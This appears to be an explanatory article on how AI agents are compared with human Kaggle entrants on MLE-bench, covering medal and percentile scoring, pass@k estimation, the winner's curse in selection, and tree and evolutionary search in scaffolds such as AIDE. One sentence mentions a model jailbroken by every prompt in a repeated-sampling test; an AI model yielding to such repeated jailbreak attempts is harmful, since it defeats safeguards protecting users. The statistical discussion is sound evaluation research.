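# Best-of-k sampling and tree search in comparisons of AI agents with human machine learning engineers

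## How are AI agents scored against people on machine learning engineering tasks?

Best-of-k sampling and tree search are two ways to get a better result from an AI system by letting it try many times. In best-of-k sampling, the system makes k separate attempts at the same task, and a rule selects one. In tree search, a program repeatedly picks an earlier attempt and has the system revise it, producing a tree of linked attempts. Both are common in machine learning engineering, the job of building models that learn from data to make predictions. Attempts there are easy to grade because anyone who has the right answers can count how many predictions match them. Researchers can use the same grading to compare an AI system with people who worked on the same problem. For the human results, they mostly use Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions and keeps the final rankings.

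### How a Kaggle competition works

One of these competitions came from Cdiscount, a French online retailer, which asked entrants to sort product pictures into categories. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports 7,069,896 training examples labelled with the right category and 1,768,182 unlabelled test examples. An entry is a file with one predicted category for each test example, and the score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right.

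A sensible entrant sets aside some of the seven million examples as validation data, trains on the rest, and scores the model on the examples it has not seen. She can compute this validation score as often as she likes, for every idea she tries.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes a further check that Kaggle adds. Kaggle divides the test examples into a public and a private part, then shuffles them together and releases them all, so that entrants should not know which part an example belongs to. In the Cdiscount competition, the public part held 530,455 examples and the private part 1,237,727. When an entrant uploads predictions, Kaggle scores both parts but shows only the public score, on a public leaderboard. When the competition closes, Kaggle releases the private scores, which decide the ranking.

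The second part is needed because someone who uploads a hundred variants and keeps the one with the best public score has selected partly for skill and partly for luck on those particular examples, and the luck will not carry over. Kaggle also limits uploads, often to five a day. According to a handbook from the publisher Packt, two submissions per competitor go forward to the private scoring, either the two with the best public scores or two that the competitor picks. So the people on a Kaggle leaderboard also tried many variants and kept a few.

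### Agents, scaffolds, runs and candidate solutions

In this field, an agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the output and continues on its own. A scaffold (many papers say "harness") is an ordinary program that prompts the model, executes its code and determines what to try next. A candidate solution is a complete program that trains a model and produces predictions. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to time limit.

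AIDE is a scaffold built for Kaggle-style problems. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it has the model draft a few programs, repair the ones that crash, and then make one change at a time to the best working one. Each program computes a validation score on data held out from the training set. When time runs out, AIDE submits the program with the best validation score, and only that program is scored on the hidden test data.

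A single run of an agent can include many attempts at a solution. When Ko and colleagues gave AIDE a small open model (Qwen3.5-9B) and eight hours per task, it executed about 145 programs per run, of which 84% crashed and 13% finished cleanly. The result of one run was therefore already selected from about nineteen working programs. Best-of-k usually counts whole runs, so it adds a second round of selection.

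The scaffold also has a large effect on the score. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o in three scaffolds, and it earned medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. In OpenHands and MLAB, which are general-purpose scaffolds, the agent tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until the one-day time limit. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, scaffold and time limit.

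### MLE-bench

Most current comparisons with people on these tasks use MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues built at OpenAI. They started from 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, excluded the loosely vetted community ones, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for tasks that resemble modern engineering work and can be graded locally. At least two engineers checked each of the 75 tasks selected. The team also sorted the tasks by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding training time. They labeled 22 tasks Low (under two hours), 38 Medium (two to ten hours), and 15 High (more than ten hours).

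Kaggle often keeps its test data private even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split a new test set from the training data, usually a tenth of it. For Cdiscount, a tenth is about 707,000 examples. An agent trains on the other 6.4 million or so, and its accuracy on the new test set is ranked on a leaderboard of people who were scored on a different 1.2 million examples. The team checked that sample submissions score about the same on the old and new test sets, and expects the comparison to hold "especially on average". That expectation is reasonable for the 75 tasks together but weaker for any single task where the top scores are very close.

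Each run lasts at most 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 graphics card. The agent gets the competition's description and data. It can check at any time whether its submission file has a valid format, but the checking tool returns no score, so the agent has only the validation scores it computes itself. Human entrants saw a public score after every upload. The agent may not write predictions from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions, and a plagiarism detector compares its code with the competition's top 50 public notebooks.

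One pass over all 75 tasks takes 1,800 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), and the standard protocol requires three passes, so many groups use a subset. MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 Low tasks. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) uses MLE-bench-30 because Lite leans so heavily towards easy tasks. It reports that this subset, which OpenAI used in the GPT-5 system card, has 5 Low, 20 Medium and 5 High tasks. The choice of subset can change an agent's score considerably. The strongest agent in the original paper, OpenAI's o1-preview model in the AIDE scaffold, won medals on 34.3% of Low tasks, 8.8% of Medium and 10.0% of High, or 16.9% overall, so its score on Lite would be about twice its score on the full set. Ko and colleagues use only 17 of the 22 Lite tasks, leaving out five on which their agents rarely make progress.

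Hardware and time limits also differ between papers. *MLExpert* (2026) reports Lite results from 12-hour runs on an Nvidia H200, a much larger card than the A10. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give their agent eight H200s at once. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) uses two RTX 4090 cards and takes its baselines from the results that MLE-bench reports, because rerunning them would cost too much. *Praxist* (2026) runs all its comparisons on one pool of machines and keeps them separate from the public MLE-bench leaderboard because the entries there come from different run conditions. That caution seems right. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) observes that published results almost always differ in model and hardware and rarely rest on more than three runs per task, and that the winning margin can be smaller than the spread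 between runs of the same agent.

### From a score to a medal

Raw scores do not average across tasks, since one competition measures accuracy and the next some error in metres. MLE-bench gets round this by converting each score into a position on the human leaderboard. It uses the private leaderboard, because Chan and colleagues found that submissions sometimes overfit the public one, and applies Kaggle's own cut-offs for medals:

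| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entered |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entered |

The main metric for MLE-bench is the medal rate, the share of runs whose score would have earned at least a bronze medal. The grading code applies the medal cut-offs even to competitions in which Kaggle gave no medals.

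Under the thresholds in the table, the relative position needed for a medal depends on the size of the competition. In a competition with 50 teams, 20th place earns a bronze, while in one with 1,221 teams the bronzes stop at 122nd place. Chan and colleagues intend a given medal to reflect a similar level of achievement in every competition, and the sliding scale serves that aim if large competitions attract many casual entrants.

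### Percentile rank

Several groups now prefer a measure without cut-offs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues define the percentile rank as

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of entries on the leaderboard and R is the agent's place, counting the best as 1. First place gives 100 and last place gives 0. An agent that comes 20th of 50 gets 100 × 30 / 49, or 61.2, and a bronze medal.

Now take a real case from Ko and colleagues, a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs, with 1,221 teams. Of these, 150 share a perfect score of 1.0 on the competition's metric. An agent that scores 0.99996 comes in behind all of them, in 151st place, so its percentile rank is 100 × 1,070 / 1,220, or 87.7. It wins no medal at all, since every medal place sits at exactly 1.0. A bronze at the 61st percentile and nothing at the 88th is an extreme pairing, but both follow from the rules. (Ko and colleagues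 and Brilliantov and colleagues count simply the share of entries that the agent beats. On a leaderboard of 50 that can differ from the formula by nearly two points, on one of a thousand by almost nothing.)

Hambardzumyan and colleagues give three reasons for preferring percentile: it is continuous, it reflects results across the whole leaderboard, and it avoids the noise that arises when a tiny change in score moves a run across a medal boundary. Data from Ko and colleagues, who graded 306 submissions from six search methods on 17 tasks, support this. Nine of the tasks never produced a medal, so the medal rate could not distinguish the methods there, and a single task with 50 teams supplied 17 of the 31 golds. The ranking of two methods also depended on the measure. Plain AIDE and Fusion, which merges several candidates into a new program with the help of predicted results, each won 11 medals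 in 51 runs, and AIDE had six golds to Fusion's three. Yet Fusion's mean percentile was 47.2 and AIDE's 36.9, largely because 11 of AIDE's runs ended without a valid submission, against 2 of Fusion's. Fusion is one of the methods that Ko and colleagues propose, so their preferred measure favours their own work, though their argument about noise does not depend on that.

One fault of percentile rank is that a small gain in score can produce a large gain in rank where human scores bunch together. On a task of converting written English into its spoken form, an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th, so a gain of 2.6 percentage points moves an agent past about 40% of the field. Other benchmarks use variants of percentile rank. According to *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), MLE-Dojo's HumanRank score is based on the agent's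 relative position, calculated separately on the public and private leaderboards.

### Three choices behind one number

The 16.9% for o1-preview is an average over single runs. Chan and colleagues also reported pass@8, which counts a task as solved if any one of eight runs earns a medal. With the same model, scaffold and tasks, the score rose to 34.1%.

That second figure depends on both the number of runs and which one is counted. Knowing that one of eight runs earned a medal requires the hidden test scores. A user who ran the agent eight times on a new problem would have eight prediction files and eight validation scores, and if she chose a file at random, her medal rate would again average 16.9%. Choosing the candidate with the best validation score is self-selection. Reporting the one with the best test score is oracle selection, which no real user could do in advance. Brilliantov and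 colleagues report both for the same runs of a single coding agent on 14 MLE-bench tasks. Self-selection gave a medal rate of 55.7% and a mean percentile of 66.5, while oracle selection gave 60.4% and 69.3. Both methods chose among the several submissions within one run, so the gap exists even without repeated runs. *ScienceFlow* (2026) presents such figures carefully. It lists 54 of the 75 tasks, or 72%, as having a medal in at least one of three runs, labels that count descriptive, and computes its medal rate from each run separately.

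An agent's score also depends on which human result it is compared with. In the same single runs, o1-preview earned a medal 16.9% of the time, reached gold 9.4% of the time, and beat the median human entry 29.4% of the time. Chan and colleagues also mention a more flattering comparison, with Kaggle's Grandmaster title. The title requires five gold medals, and o1-preview averaged seven across the 75 tasks. They caution that some of the competitions never granted medals, the data and grading differ slightly from the originals, and the agent could often draw on newer techniques than the entrants had. In the agent's favor, they note that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, over years of work, while the agent had a day for each.

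## How much does keeping the best of k attempts raise a score?

Keeping the best of eight runs per task, instead of running each task once, raised o1-preview's medal rate from 16.9% to 34.1% with no change to the model or scaffold. We can use basic probability to work out how large such a rise can be, and how much of it a user who cannot see the test scores would get.

### Pass or fail

Let p be the probability that one run passes a given task, for instance by earning a medal. The run fails with probability 1 − p. If k runs start afresh and share no information, they are independent, so the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The probability that at least one passes is therefore

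pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3, two runs give 51% and six give 88%.

This p applies to a single task, but a benchmark has many. For example, an agent might always pass two of ten tasks, pass each of three others 30% of the time, and never pass the remaining five. Its average p would be 0.29. The table compares the true average pass@k with the result of putting 0.29 into the formula.

| k | Formula applied task by task | Formula applied to the average p |
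|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 35.3% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 42.8% | 74.6% |
| 6 | 46.5% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 49.9% | 99.6% |

Extra attempts help only on the three tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds. It always passes two of the others and never passes the remaining five, so the score cannot exceed 50%. The same 29% average would rise to 87% at k = 6 if the agent had a 29% chance of passing each task on each attempt, but would stay at 29% if it always passed 29 tasks in a hundred and always failed the rest. The average over single runs is therefore not enough to predict pass@k.

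Real benchmarks look more like the uneven case. Ko and colleagues graded 18 submissions for each of 17 tasks. One task yielded gold 17 times out of 18, and twelve never did. The other four yielded 14 golds in 72 submissions, and these are the tasks where repetition could help. The submissions came from six search methods, so each group of 18 only approximates repeated runs of one agent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. Pass@1 was 87.2% and pass@5 was 88.0%, because all five runs got the same score on 48 of the 50 tasks.

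A task with no passes in 18 attempts need not have p = 0. If p were 5%, eighteen straight failures would still happen about 40% of the time. Tasks with such a low p have little effect on how the average score grows when k is small, but they largely determine it when k is large. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using language models that attempted 128 maths problems many times each. On any single problem, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with k, as the formula requires, but the average over all the problems fell much more slowly, following a power law.

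Suppose the values of p, the chance of solving a task on one attempt, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing k times in a row is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. For a single task with p = 0.5, the chance of failing nine times in a row is only 0.2%. The average falls more slowly because, after many attempts, nearly every task still unsolved is a very hard one. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears only if enough tasks have p close to zero. They found no power law for Llama 3 8B, which was jailbroken by every prompt in the test set within the permitted number of tries.

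### Graded scores

Most machine learning tasks return a number, such as accuracy. Suppose that an agent's scores on a task follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation s from run to run. The best of k runs then exceeds the mean by s × m(k) on average, where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral, which for the maximum becomes

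m(k) = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ is the density of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral has no simple closed form, but tables give its value as 0.56 for k = 2, 1.03 for k = 4, 1.42 for k = 8 and 1.77 for k = 16.

Each doubling of k adds less to the expected maximum than the one before. The expected maximum is at most √(2 ln k) and approaches this bound for very large k. Many authors quote the bound as the value itself, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". At k = 4, the bound is 1.67, while the actual value is 1.03. The bound is still useful for showing how flat the curve becomes. Even ten billion draws have an expected maximum of only about 6.45.

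The spread s therefore matters more than the number of attempts. Doubling the runs from 8 to 16 raises the gain by 24%, while doubling the spread doubles the gain at every k. The relevant spread is between runs on the same task, which can be much larger than the spread in an agent's overall benchmark score. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, an agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, depending on the agent. The benchmark-wide score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points, because lucky and unlucky runs on different tasks cancel out. If the per-task figures are standard deviations of roughly normal scores, keeping the best of eight runs on every task would add between 10 and 19 points. Keeping the best of three complete passes over the benchmark would add at most about 3.

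Real scores differ from a bell curve in ways that mostly reduce the gain from large k. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so good runs bunch near the top. Crashed runs form a long tail at the bottom, and an agent that often crashes gains a lot from a second attempt but little from a tenth.

### The winner's curse

So far, "the best" has meant the attempt with the highest true quality, but someone with eight candidate solutions to a new problem knows only their validation scores. Each validation score is the candidate's true quality plus an error, because the validation data are a limited sample. If true quality has standard deviation s across candidates and the errors are independent with standard deviation e, the validation scores have standard deviation √(s² + e²), and the highest of k exceeds the average by m(k) times that amount.

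A candidate can top the list by being good or by being lucky. Under normal distributions, the part of its lead that is real is on average s²/(s² + e²), the share of the variance in validation scores that comes from true quality. Multiplying the reported gain by this share gives the real gain, and the rest is overstatement. With s = 3 points, e = 4 points and k = 8:

| | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
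| Reported gain | √(s² + e²) × m(k) | 7.12 |
| Real gain | s² / √(s² + e²) × m(k) | 2.56 |
| Overstatement | e² / √(s² + e²) × m(k) | 4.56 |
| Oracle gain, if true quality were visible | s × m(k) | 4.27 |

The user believes she has gained 7.1 points but has actually gained 2.6. This overestimate is known as the winner's curse or, in decision analysis, the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In its purest form, all the options are equally good. If three options have the same true value and each is measured with a standard deviation of one, the winner looks 0.85 better than it is, on average. Smith and Winkler's simulation results, corrected in 2007, still show the overestimate shrinking as the true values move further apart. The formula also gives a smaller overestimate when s is large compared with e, because the best candidate then usually wins.

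*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that authors use the term for different quantities. Some subtract the true value of the chosen option from its estimate, which gives 4.6 points in the example. Others subtract the true value of the best option from the same estimate, which gives 2.8. A third quantity, regret, is the true value of the best option minus that of the chosen one. It is 1.7 points here and corresponds to the selection gap between oracle selection and self-selection. Because this gap leaves out the estimates, a paper can report a small one while its validation scores are far too high.

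In this model, the expected real gain and the overstatement both grow in proportion to m(k), so the real share stays at 36% however many candidates the user tries. The user can raise that share only by measuring candidates more accurately. For accuracy, the error of a validation score is about √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the true accuracy and n is the number of validation examples. At 80% accuracy, the error is 4 points with 100 examples and 2 points with 400. Keeping the best of eight candidates gives a real gain of 3.6 points with 400 examples, and the user would need about 26 candidates to match that with 100. The number of labelled examples varies enormously across the tasks in MLE-bench. On the Cdiscount product pictures, an agent can hold out a million examples, which reduces the error to a few hundredths of a point. On one kidney-imaging task, Chan and colleagues had only eight labelled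 training images and moved three into the new test set, leaving five.

The calculation ignores that candidates scored on the same validation examples share part of their error, since an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate this shared error from the error that differs between candidates. Shared error cannot change which candidate scores highest, so only the part that differs should enter the formulas as e. For similar programs, that part can be considerably smaller than the standard error of a single score.

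Hu and Tang also tested the formulas by having Qwen language models rewrite the instructions in their own prompts, four rewrites at a time, and scoring every rewrite on a small selection set and on separate held-out questions. The predicted share of a winner's lead that was real differed from the observed share by an average of 0.064 when they assumed a bell curve, and 0.034 when they used the actual distribution of quality. With 16 selection questions, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured one. Shrinking each winner's measured lead by a share estimated from the scores brought the average within 0.6 points of the held-out result, compared with 5.0 points without the correction. The test covered prompts and question answering, not programs that train models, so it supports the formulas but does not show how large the effect is in machine learning engineering.

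Repeated selection on the same questions inflated scores further. After up to twenty rounds of keeping the best rewrite whenever it beat the current program, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Many search scaffolds also accept whatever scores higher, and this rule favors lucky results. If a change makes the program worse by one standard deviation of the noise, it will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured effect will be too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

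In the same model, suppose the bronze cut-off is one standard deviation of true quality above the agent's average, so that a single run earns a medal 16% of the time. At least one of eight runs earns a medal 75% of the time, which is the agent's pass@8. But a user who submits the run with the best validation score, with s = 3 and e = 4 as before, earns a medal only about 43% of the time, because noise in the validation scores can lead her to pick a worse run.

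Oracle selection, which reports the best of k test scores, also inflates the result somewhat. A finite test set gives a noisy measure of quality, so the highest score tends to exceed the true quality of even the best candidate. The excess is small with a large test set but can be substantial with a small one.

### Estimating best-of-k from a limited number of runs

Measuring pass@8 directly would take eight runs for each observation, and many observations. Researchers instead make n runs of each task, count the c runs that passed, and consider every possible group of k runs that they could have drawn. The share of groups with at least one pass is

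1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 2 of 16 runs earn a medal. There are 12,870 groups of eight, of which 3,003 contain no medal, so the estimate of pass@8 is 76.7%. Each group is a fair sample of k runs, so the average over all of them is right on average, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) turns that argument into a proof. The obvious alternative is to put the observed rate of 2/16 into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 65.6%. That method comes out too low on average, as *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows, for the same reason that the average p misled in the ten-task example: the curve bends.

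The group method needs at least k runs of every task. When k exceeds the number of runs, n, researchers have to extrapolate with a statistical model, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The group method also becomes unreliable well before k reaches n. If one run in 16 passes, the estimate is k/16, so a single lucky run gives a task a score of 50% at k = 8 and 100% at k = 16. At k = n, the estimate rests on one group, so every task scores either 0 or 100%. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) shows the effect on 30 competition maths problems, with eight attempts at each and 16 repeats of the procedure. Pass@1 was 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between repeats, and pass@8 was 56.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. *ScienceFlow* counts tasks with a medal in at least one of three runs. That count is also an estimate with k equal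 to n, which is a good reason to call it descriptive.

For graded scores, the groups of k runs can be drawn with or without repetition. Suppose four runs score 70, 72, 75 and 83. The six pairs of different runs have an average maximum of 78.5. If the same run may appear twice in a pair, as in the bootstrap, a common statistical method, the average is 77.6. The difference is larger at k = 4. The only group of four different runs has a maximum of 83, while drawing with repetition gives an average of 80.3 because many of the draws miss the best run. Drawing without repetition gives an unbiased estimate. Repetition biases the estimate downwards, and the bias grows as k approaches the number of runs.

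Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, simulated sets of 30 training runs and found that the biased method, drawing with repetition, had a smaller average squared error than the unbiased one because its results varied less from set to set. They then trained two kinds of text classifier 100 times each and repeatedly drew 15 to 30 runs of both. The unbiased method more often ranked the worse classifier first at the full budget. They recommend the biased method, which needs no resampling because *Show Your Work* (2019) gives a formula for it. Its estimates also err on the low side, which makes it the more cautious choice for a claim about how high an agent can reach.

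Both methods assume independent runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that break this assumption by treating the test cases of one submission as separate attempts. Counting the nodes of one search tree as k attempts would be a similar mistake, because each node is a revision of an earlier one. The formulas here cannot show whether linked attempts do better than k separate runs, which would have to be tested by experiment.

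### MLE-bench's experiment with repeated runs

Chan and colleagues used the group formula in 2024, with 36 runs per task for GPT-4o and 16 for o1-preview, both in the AIDE scaffold. They plotted pass@k only up to half the number of runs, which avoids the least reliable estimates. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% at k = 1 to 17.0% at k = 6, and o1-preview's roughly doubled over the same range.

GPT-4o with six attempts matched o1-preview with one, but its six attempts at the 75 tasks took up to 10,800 GPU-hours, compared with up to 1,800 for a single attempt.

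A doubling is far less than the average p would predict. If GPT-4o had an 8.7% chance on every task, six attempts would give 42%. If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance on every task, eight would give 77%. The agents' chances must therefore have differed greatly between tasks. The GPT-4o figures fit almost exactly if it had an even chance on 13 of the 75 tasks and no chance on the other 62. In that case, six attempts would already have collected nearly all the available medals. Other mixtures also fit, including some with a few certain medals and many very unlikely ones, and under those the score would keep rising slowly over many more attempts. The gain depends on how an agent's chances vary across tasks, so a doubling at k = 6 is not a rule that carries over to newer agents, whose chances on the same tasks are different.

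Within each run, AIDE used its own validation scores to choose what to submit, which Chan and colleagues call an imperfect method. The best of the runs was then picked by test score (oracle selection), so 34.1% is an upper limit for a user who makes eight runs and can submit only one file. How near that user could get to the limit depends on how well validation scores predict test scores.

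## How does a search scaffold turn one model into many linked attempts?

Within a single run of AIDE, almost every attempt after the first few starts from an earlier one, which a fixed rule selects. The best-of-k formulas, by contrast, assume that every attempt starts from scratch.

### AIDE step by step

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine learning engineering as the search for one program. If S is the set of all programs that a language model could write, and h(s) is the validation score of program s, the aim is to find

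s* = argmax h(s), over all s in S

which means the program with the highest score. A program's score does not depend on how the language model came to write it. AIDE can therefore drop the long conversation that general-purpose agents keep, in which every action and output goes into the next prompt until the prompt is full. It stores each program and its score as a node in a tree, and sends the language model a short prompt about one node at a time.

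An AIDE run starts with drafts. For each draft, the language model writes a plan of a few sentences and a single Python file that trains a predictive model, prints a validation score and saves predictions for the test data. AIDE runs the file, and a language model reads the output to extract the score and flag any crash. *AIDE ML*, the open-source version from Weco, the company behind AIDE, defaults to five drafts and 20 improvement steps.

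Once AIDE has enough drafts, it applies the same rule at every step. If a program has crashed and has repair attempts left, the language model gets the code and the error message and tries to fix the bug without changing the approach. Otherwise, the model gets the best working program and makes one change, such as switching the training procedure or adding an input feature. Jiang and colleagues limit it to one change so that they can measure its effect directly. The new program becomes a child of the old one, and the cycle repeats until time runs out and AIDE submits the highest-scoring program.

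Each prompt also contains a summary of the designs tried so far, with their scores, and a brief description of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names. The language model can then learn from the whole tree without reading all of it.

Because AIDE always tries to improve the current best program, it can get stuck at a local optimum, a program that no single change improves even though a very different one would score higher. Jiang and colleagues give an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. When asked to build an agent for programming contests, AIDE tended to repeat small patches instead of finding new strategies.

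### The five parts of a search agent

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes AIDE as one case of a general design with five parts. Separating the parts lets the researchers change one part while holding the others fixed.

| Part | What it does | In AIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness function F | Estimates how good a program is | Average validation score from five-fold cross-validation |
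| Selection policy | Chooses which earlier programs to work on | The best-scoring program, or a broken one |
| Operators | Make a new program from old ones | Draft, debug, improve and memory |
| Operator policy | Decides which operator to apply | The fixed rule above |
| Stopping rule | Ends the search | A time limit or a maximum number of programs |

Five-fold cross-validation splits the training data into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. This uses every labelled example for validation once, but requires five training runs.

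Toledo and colleagues note that the function F can differ between nodes. Each program contains its own scoring code, so two nodes' scores may come from different splits of the data, which is one source of error when comparing them.

An operator can be a prompt, a hand-written program or a complete agent. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' AIRA2 scaffold, the operator that revises a program is an agent that can inspect the data, run small trials and fix its own errors before it submits the result. One AIRA2 node can therefore contain more work than several AIDE nodes.

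### Greedy selection and tree search

A greedy policy works on the node with the highest fitness:

v* = argmax F(v), over all nodes v in the tree

Monte Carlo tree search also sometimes explores branches that look worse but that it has tried less. In games, it traditionally estimates a position's value by simulating play from there to the end, a step called a rollout. Toledo and colleagues leave out rollouts because running a program already produces a score.

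Each node v keeps a count N(v) of the scores obtained at that node and below it, and their average Q(v). When a new program gets a score F, the scaffold updates every node u on the path back to the root:

N(u) ← N(u) + 1

Q(u) ← Q(u) + (F − Q(u)) / N(u)

To choose where to work next, the scaffold starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest UCT score (short for "upper confidence bounds for trees"). For a child v of node u, this is

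UCT(v) = Q(v) + c·√(log N(u) / (N(v) + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Q(v) favours branches that have done well, and the square root favours branches with few visits. The constant c sets the balance between them. When the scaffold reaches a node without children, the language model writes several for it, five in the experiments of Toledo and colleagues. They rescale all scores so that the worst so far is 0 and the best is 1, which lets them use the same c, normally 0.25, on every task.

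An invented tree shows how the two policies differ. It has three drafts, and each expansion makes three children.

| Node | Made from | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty starting point | none |
| 1 | 0 | 82% |
| 2 | 0 | 80% |
| 3 | 0 | 72% |
| 4 | 1 | 79% |
| 5 | 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 1 | 84% |
| 7 | 2 | 83% |
| 8 | 2 | 78% |
| 9 | 2 | 76% |

After the three drafts, both policies pick node 1. Greedy search makes one child at a time and stays at node 1 while nodes 4 and 5 score lower, so both policies build the same first six programs. Greedy search then moves to node 6, the new best at 84%. Tree search compares the three drafts at the top of the tree, with 72% rescaled to 0 and 84% to 1:

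| Draft | Visits | Average accuracy | Q | Exploration term | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80.5% | 0.708 | 0.167 | 0.876 |
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 0.667 | 0.335 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 1 | 72% | 0 | 0.335 | 0.335 |

The search goes to node 2, whose branch has almost the same average as the first branch but a quarter of the visits, and makes nodes 7, 8 and 9. The first branch then has a UCT score of 0.894 and the second 0.789, so the search returns to the first branch and picks node 6. Nodes 7, 8 and 9 took three training runs, and none scored above 84%. If node 7 had scored 86%, it would have taken the lead. Greedy search could not have found it, because node 2 would never again be the best node in the tree.

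The value of c matters a lot here. Below about 0.06, tree search would have gone straight to node 6 as well. At 0.25, it still hardly explores the weakest draft, node 3. If the other two branches kept an average Q of 0.7, it would not return to node 3 until the tree held more than 2,500 scored programs. At 0.75, the highest value Toledo and colleagues tried, it would return once the tree held about a dozen.

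### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary policy keeps a population of programs and draws parents from it at random, with better programs more likely to be drawn. In the version of Toledo and colleagues, the population has a fixed size and the chance of selecting program v is

p(v) = F(v) / ΣF(u)

where the sum runs over the whole population. The scaffold then either improves one parent or combines two, and the new programs replace the weakest ones.

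This rule depends on the scale of the scores. With the raw accuracies of the nine programs above, it would choose the best program with a probability of 11.8% and the worst with 10.1%, which is close to picking at random. Rescaling the accuracies to run from 0 to 1 changes these probabilities to 19% and 0%. But if node 3 had scored 5% because of a mistake, rescaling would put the other eight programs near 1, and the choice among them would again be almost random.

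Hambardzumyan and colleagues avoid the problem by using ranks. If N is the size of the population and program i has rank r(i), with 1 as the best, its chance of selection is

p(i) = (N − r(i) + 1)^(1/T) / Σ (N − r(j) + 1)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all programs j. T is called the temperature. The table applies the formula to the nine programs.

| Program | Rank | T = 0.05 | T = 0.2 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
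| Node 6 (84%) | 1 | 90.8% | 48.9% | 20.0% |
| Node 7 (83%) | 2 | 8.6% | 27.1% | 17.8% |
| Node 1 (82%) | 3 | 0.6% | 13.9% | 15.6% |
| Node 2 (80%) | 4 | under 0.1% | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| The other five together | 5 to 9 | under 0.1% | 3.7% | 33.3% |

As the temperature T approaches zero, the policy almost always picks the best program, while a high T spreads the choice more evenly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use T = 0.2. The same temperature favors the best program less as the population grows. With 100 programs at this setting, the best one has a 5.8% chance of being picked, and the top ten together have a 47% chance.

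### Memory and crossover

Memory is the information about the rest of the tree that the language model receives when it works on one node. In AIDE, it is a running summary of every earlier design, included in each draft and improve prompt. Toledo and colleagues suspected that this overloads the prompt and makes new ideas resemble old ones. Their own draft and improve prompts include only the other children of the same node, so that the language model tries something different from them. Their debug prompts include the whole chain of earlier repairs, so that it doesn't undo a fix and then redo it. They also prompt for simple ideas at first and more elaborate ones as a node gains children. AIDE's average medal rate hardly changed when Toledo and colleagues switched its memory off, so memory may matter less than its designers hope.

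Crossover gives the language model two programs and asks it to combine their best features. In the invented tree, it could join nodes 6 and 7, which come from different drafts. If node 6 had better data cleaning and node 7 a better network, the child could have both. Without crossover, the search would have to rediscover one of these improvements. The child has two parents, so the tree becomes a graph. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use crossover for 15% of new programs and single-parent revision for the rest.

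### How linked attempts differ from independent ones

Programs that descend from the same draft resemble each other, and if that draft misread the task, so will most of its descendants. Suppose that any two of k attempts have a correlation of ρ, while their average and their standard deviation s stay as before. The expected lead of the best attempt over the average shrinks from s × m(k) to

s × m(k) × √(1 − ρ)

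At ρ = 0.5, eight attempts gain about 1.0 standard deviations instead of 1.42, roughly what four independent attempts would gain.
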